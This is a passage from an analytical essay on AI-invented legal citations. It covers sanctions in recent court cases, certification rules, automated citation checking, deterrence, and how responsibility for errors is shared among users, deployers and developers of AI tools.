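An unchecked citation can hurt someone else more than the person who failed to check it. Justice McCool (2026), in *Laurie Ibach and Mark Stewart v. Bruce Stewart*, describes an appeal to the Alabama Supreme Court over a family trust. The opposing side pointed out invented cases and quotations in the appellants' opening brief. In a footnote to his reply, the appellants' lawyer apologised for misquoting two articles, blamed an AI tool and promised that the mistake "will not recur", but he also cited two more cases that don't exist in the same footnote.

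The court ordered the lawyer to pay $17,200 towards the other side's costs and referred him to the state bar. He can't file anything else in that court unless another lawyer also signs it. The court also dismissed the appeal, so his clients lost their chance to have the judges consider their arguments. Justice Sellers objected that the clients had surely not authorised invented cases. He would have ruled against them on the merits, reaching the same result for a better reason. Justice Cook agreed to the dismissal because the lawyer had repeated the error after apologising, but thought that sanctions should generally fall on the lawyer.

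In Georgia, a judge failed to catch false citations. Hannah Payne, who was serving a life sentence for murder, had asked for a new trial. The prosecutor used AI to draft her briefs against the request and a proposed order for the judge to sign, and didn't verify the citations. The judge's order denying the request contained at least nine citations to cases that don't exist or don't support the point. The state's Supreme Court cancelled the order and said that neither side's lawyers could draft the new one (Justice Land, *Payne v. State*, 2026).

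The court suspended the prosecutor from practising before it for six months and admonished her office. Two justices dissented from the admonishment because the district attorney had already disciplined the prosecutor and promised new policies. The court didn't penalise the trial judge, but it strongly encouraged judges to review proposed orders carefully. The case shows that a second reviewer helps only if they also open the sources.

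A Québec court annulled an arbitrator's decision because he had improperly delegated his role to AI. The arbitrator, a private decision-maker, had rejected a clinic's claim against a health authority for about C$1.2 million because it came too late. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) reports that every legal authority in his decision was invented. The arbitrator said he had written the reasoning himself, then asked a legal AI tool for additional authorities, which he didn't check. The court added that minor AI errors wouldn't always lead to annulment.

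If the arbitrator's account is accurate, he did not rely on the citations to reach his conclusion, although readers would assume he did. People who ask a chatbot to "add sources" to a finished report create the same false impression, even when the sources are real.

### How much a second signature requires

American courts often require lawyers from another state to work with local counsel, a lawyer who already practises there. Judges disagree about how much local counsel must check. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had broken professional rules but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two. The third, local counsel, had received the brief at the last minute but still took responsibility for its errors.

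According to UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist*, an Oregon court ordered local counsel who had failed to participate meaningfully to pay 15% of the opponents' costs for one set of briefs, more than $14,000. In a Mississippi case described in *Nonexistent Case Citations on Both Sides, Rubberstamping by Local Counsel*, a court held that local counsel on both sides had breached their duties, even though neither knew their colleagues had used AI.

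The Oregon and Mississippi approach makes the second signature more useful, because lawyers would have a reason to send briefs late if lateness were a good excuse for not reading them. But the Delaware judge also had a reasonable point, since someone who admits responsibility deserves a lighter penalty than someone who created the problem and hid it.

### Certificates and screening

Some courts have responded with new rules. The Supreme Court of Florida's *Amendments to Florida Rule of General Practice and Judicial Administration 2.515* (2026), which took effect in June, require anyone who signs a filing to state that the legal authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited". Lawyers already had to accept responsibility for what they filed, but LawNext's *Florida Supreme Court Tackles AI Hallucinations with New Rule* (2026) notes that the new version also expressly authorises sanctions.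 Walter's *Rules Round-Up* lists a reprimand, contempt and striking the document among the sanctions.

The change replaced a mix of local orders that made filers disclose or certify their use of AI (Jones Day, *Supreme Court of Florida Creates Statewide Standard for Artificial Intelligence Certification*, 2026). Requiring filers to certify their citations seems better than requiring them to disclose their software. A judge can check whether a case exists without knowing how the filer wrote the brief, and a made-up case does the same harm whether a person or an AI invented it. The wording is less clear about misrepresented sources. A lawyer could argue that a real case under the right name is "accurately cited" even if it doesn't support the point, although Florida's judges may well read the phrase more broadly.

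A certificate adds a promise but no check of the claims. Liu and colleagues point out that sanctions come after the harm. They favour automated checking, free access to case law and better guidance for people without lawyers. For example, a court could use software to look up every citation in a document as soon as someone files it.

Such a system shouldn't reject a document automatically. About 10% of the distinct citations in the genuine briefs that Liu's team collected couldn't be found in CourtListener. If the gaps are spread evenly, a correct brief with 20 citations has an 88% chance of containing at least one that the software can't find (1 − 0.9²⁰). Asking the filer for a copy of each missing decision would make more sense. The *Farris* court also demanded copies, but only after the judges had done the initial checking.

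### Do sanctions deter?

Many judges think that mild sanctions have failed. Liu and colleagues quote a 2025 Indiana decision in which the court wrote that "lesser sanctions have been insufficient to deter the conduct". UIC Law Library counts 367 federal cases with AI errors in 2025 and more than 220 in the first three months of 2026, even though penalties were rising. In one 2026 case, *Whiting v. City of Athens*, an appeals court fined two lawyers $15,000 each and made them pay over $30,000 of their opponents' legal fees.

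Some lawyers repeat the mistake after a court has dealt with them. Bloomberg Government's *New Jersey Lawyer Fined $5,000 for Second Misuse of AI* (2026) describes one who had asked for a "modest deterrent penalty" of $950. The Daily Record (2026) reports on another who had to explain bad citations a few months after a different judge sternly warned him about the same problem.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. No list includes the lawyers who became more careful after reading about *Mata*, so repeat offenders show only that sanctions don't deter everyone. The number of cases can also rise while people become more careful. If AI-assisted filings triple and cases with false citations double, the share of filings with a known problem falls by a third. Nobody knows how many filings involve AI. The most recent counts in Charlotin's list have fallen, but they are incomplete.

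A rough calculation suggests that a fine might persuade a lawyer to look up cited cases but not to read them. Suppose a lawyer who files a draft with 30 unchecked citations has a 5% chance of being fined $5,000 for a false one. The expected cost of not checking is $250. Looking up all 30 cases at one minute each takes half an hour, or $150 of the lawyer's time at $300 an hour. Reading the relevant part of each case for another ten minutes takes five more hours, or $1,500.

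On these invented numbers, the fine gives the lawyer a reason to confirm that the cases exist but not to read them. The fine alone would have to be about $30,000 to justify reading them. Damage to a lawyer's reputation or licence may matter far more than the fine, and most lawyers presumably don't want to mislead judges. Still, more frequent detection could work as well as heavier penalties, because doubling the chance of getting caught has the same effect on the expected cost as doubling the fine.

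Some judges are trying to catch more AI errors by expecting lawyers to check their opponents' filings. The ABA Journal reports that in at least two cases, judges refused to award legal fees or grant relief to lawyers who hadn't pointed out their opponents' AI errors. In *Ibach*, Justice Mendheim called opposing counsel "the first gatekeeper". Opponents have a strong incentive to look, so this probably catches more errors. But it makes the innocent side pay for the checking, at least at first, and it doesn't help when neither side has a lawyer.

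### People who can't check

Self-represented people, who account for about 60% of the known American cases, have the same duty to check but fewer means. Liu and colleagues note that these litigants lack access to commercial databases and often don't know that AI can invent cases. AI also helps them write longer filings, which contain more citations to check. A free search will confirm many real cases, but someone who finds nothing can't tell an invented case from one behind a paywall. Many people also lack the legal knowledge to notice when a decision doesn't support the point it is cited for.

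Rule 11 requires an inquiry that is reasonable "under the circumstances", so a judge can expect less from someone without legal training. It is fairer to judge such a person on honesty than on skill. In *Daniel Jaiyong An v. Archblock, Inc* (Will, 2025), a judge on Delaware's Court of Chancery found incorrect citations in a self-represented man's motion. According to Ropes & Gray, she denied the motion permanently because he hadn't been forthright about his use of AI, and set conditions for his future filings.

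Lenient treatment doesn't help the other side, which still has to answer arguments based on cases that don't exist. Threatening people with penalties won't help either, because they can't do what is being asked of them. The company that provides the AI tool is much better placed to help here, for instance by linking each case to a free copy and leaving out any case it can't find.

### User, deployer or developer

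Courts put nearly all of the responsibility on the user. According to *Lawyer Hit With $4,000 Sanction For AI's Fake Cites* (Mealey's, 2026), the false citations in a Pennsylvania case came from one of the "most premier and frequently utilized legal research tools", but the lawyer still had to pay the sanction. The *Farris* court held that lawyers have the same duty whatever tools they use.

Courts have good reasons to hold the user responsible. The user decides whether to rely on an answer and what for, and can open the source first. Giving one person the final responsibility also prevents everyone from blaming someone else. But courts focus on users partly because judges have limited power. A judge can order the lawyer in a case to explain a brief, but the company that made the software is usually not a party. That limit doesn't apply to a hospital or a government deciding who should answer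 for AI-generated claims.

The deployer is the organisation that sets up an AI system for its staff or customers. It chooses the model, the documents the system can search and the time people have for review. Courts already hold some employers responsible along with the lawyers who work for them. UIC Law Library describes a Chicago case in which the judge ordered a lawyer to pay $10,000 and the law firm to pay $49,500. Holding both responsible seems right when the firm provides the tool and sets the deadlines, because a fine on one employee gives the firm little reason to change either.

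The developer trains the model and can sometimes fix an error for everyone at once. If 10,000 people each spend a minute looking up a case, they spend about 167 hours in total. A lookup built into the product would save most of that time. The developer can also measure how often the model makes each kind of mistake, which an individual user can't do from a few answers. But the developer doesn't know whether someone will use a claim in a school essay or to buy medical pumps. If it had to pay for every false claim, it might stop offering the service to people who can't afford a lawyer.

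| | Can do well | Can't easily do |
|---|---|---|
| User | Open the source and decide whether the claim is good enough for the purpose | Measure how often the model makes this kind of error |
| Deployer | Choose the system, allow time for review and keep the records | Read every answer |
| Developer | Test the model, publish its error rates and build in lookups | Know what each user will do with an answer |

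Each of the three should therefore answer for what it controls. A developer who advertises a misleading error rate should be held responsible even though users have a duty to check, and so should a user who never opens the source, even if the error rate is good.

### When a signature becomes a formality

The main objection to relying on users is that they may sign without checking. In the Pennsylvania case, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania (2026) found that local counsel, brought in to sign and file a brief, had filed it with several false citations. Mayer Brown describes a California case in which a supervising partner never read the brief his associate had prepared with AI.

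Others may not have enough time. At the rates found in *The New Pro Se*, a 5,000-word complaint has about 30 citations if AI wrote it, up from about 20 before ChatGPT. The time needed for review grows in proportion:

review time = number of citations × (minutes to look one up + minutes to read it)

The table again assumes one minute to look up a case and ten minutes to read the relevant part.

| Citations to check | Looking them up | Looking them up and reading them |
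|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 minutes | 3 hours 40 minutes |
| 30 | 30 minutes | 5 hours 30 minutes |
| 60 | 1 hour | 11 hours |
| 150 (five documents with 30 each) | 2 hours 30 minutes | 27 hours 30 minutes |

A partner who signs five such documents a week would spend most of the week reading cases. Liu and colleagues expect the total to keep growing, partly because cheaper drafting probably means more documents. After fake citations turned up in one of its motions, the law firm Butler Snow hired another firm, whose 28 reviewers rechecked more than 2,400 citations, according to the ABA Journal's *5 hallucinated cases lead federal judge to kick 3 Butler Snow lawyers*. At 11 minutes each, that would take more than 440 hours.

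But lack of time is a poor excuse for skipping the lookup. When a lawyer complained of a short deadline, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Indiana (2025) noted that it had identified the non-existent citation in less time than he had been given to write the brief.

Checking a sample of citations isn't enough for someone who certifies that every citation in a document is right. If 2 of 30 citations are false and a reviewer checks 10 at random, the reviewer has a 44% chance of missing both (20/30 × 19/29). Sampling is still a reasonable way to estimate a system's error rate.

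A reviewer who signs for particular checks would be more honest than one who writes a single "approved" at the end of a report, which could mean that they opened every source or only glanced at the first page. The deployer could require a name next to each important claim and a note of what that person opened. It could also tell the model to make fewer claims. A model can add 30 citations in a minute, but a reviewer who has only an hour is much more likely to properly check a report with five important claims and one good source for each.

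In the pump example, the buyer could sign a statement next to the failure rate: "I opened a copy of the hospital's memo and found 31 failures in 1,000 uses." The buyer would then answer for having read the memo correctly. Whoever set up the assistant would answer for letting it report 1,200 uses without mentioning that its sources disagreed. The developer would answer for its published error rates, including the rate for figures that the model calculates from several pages.
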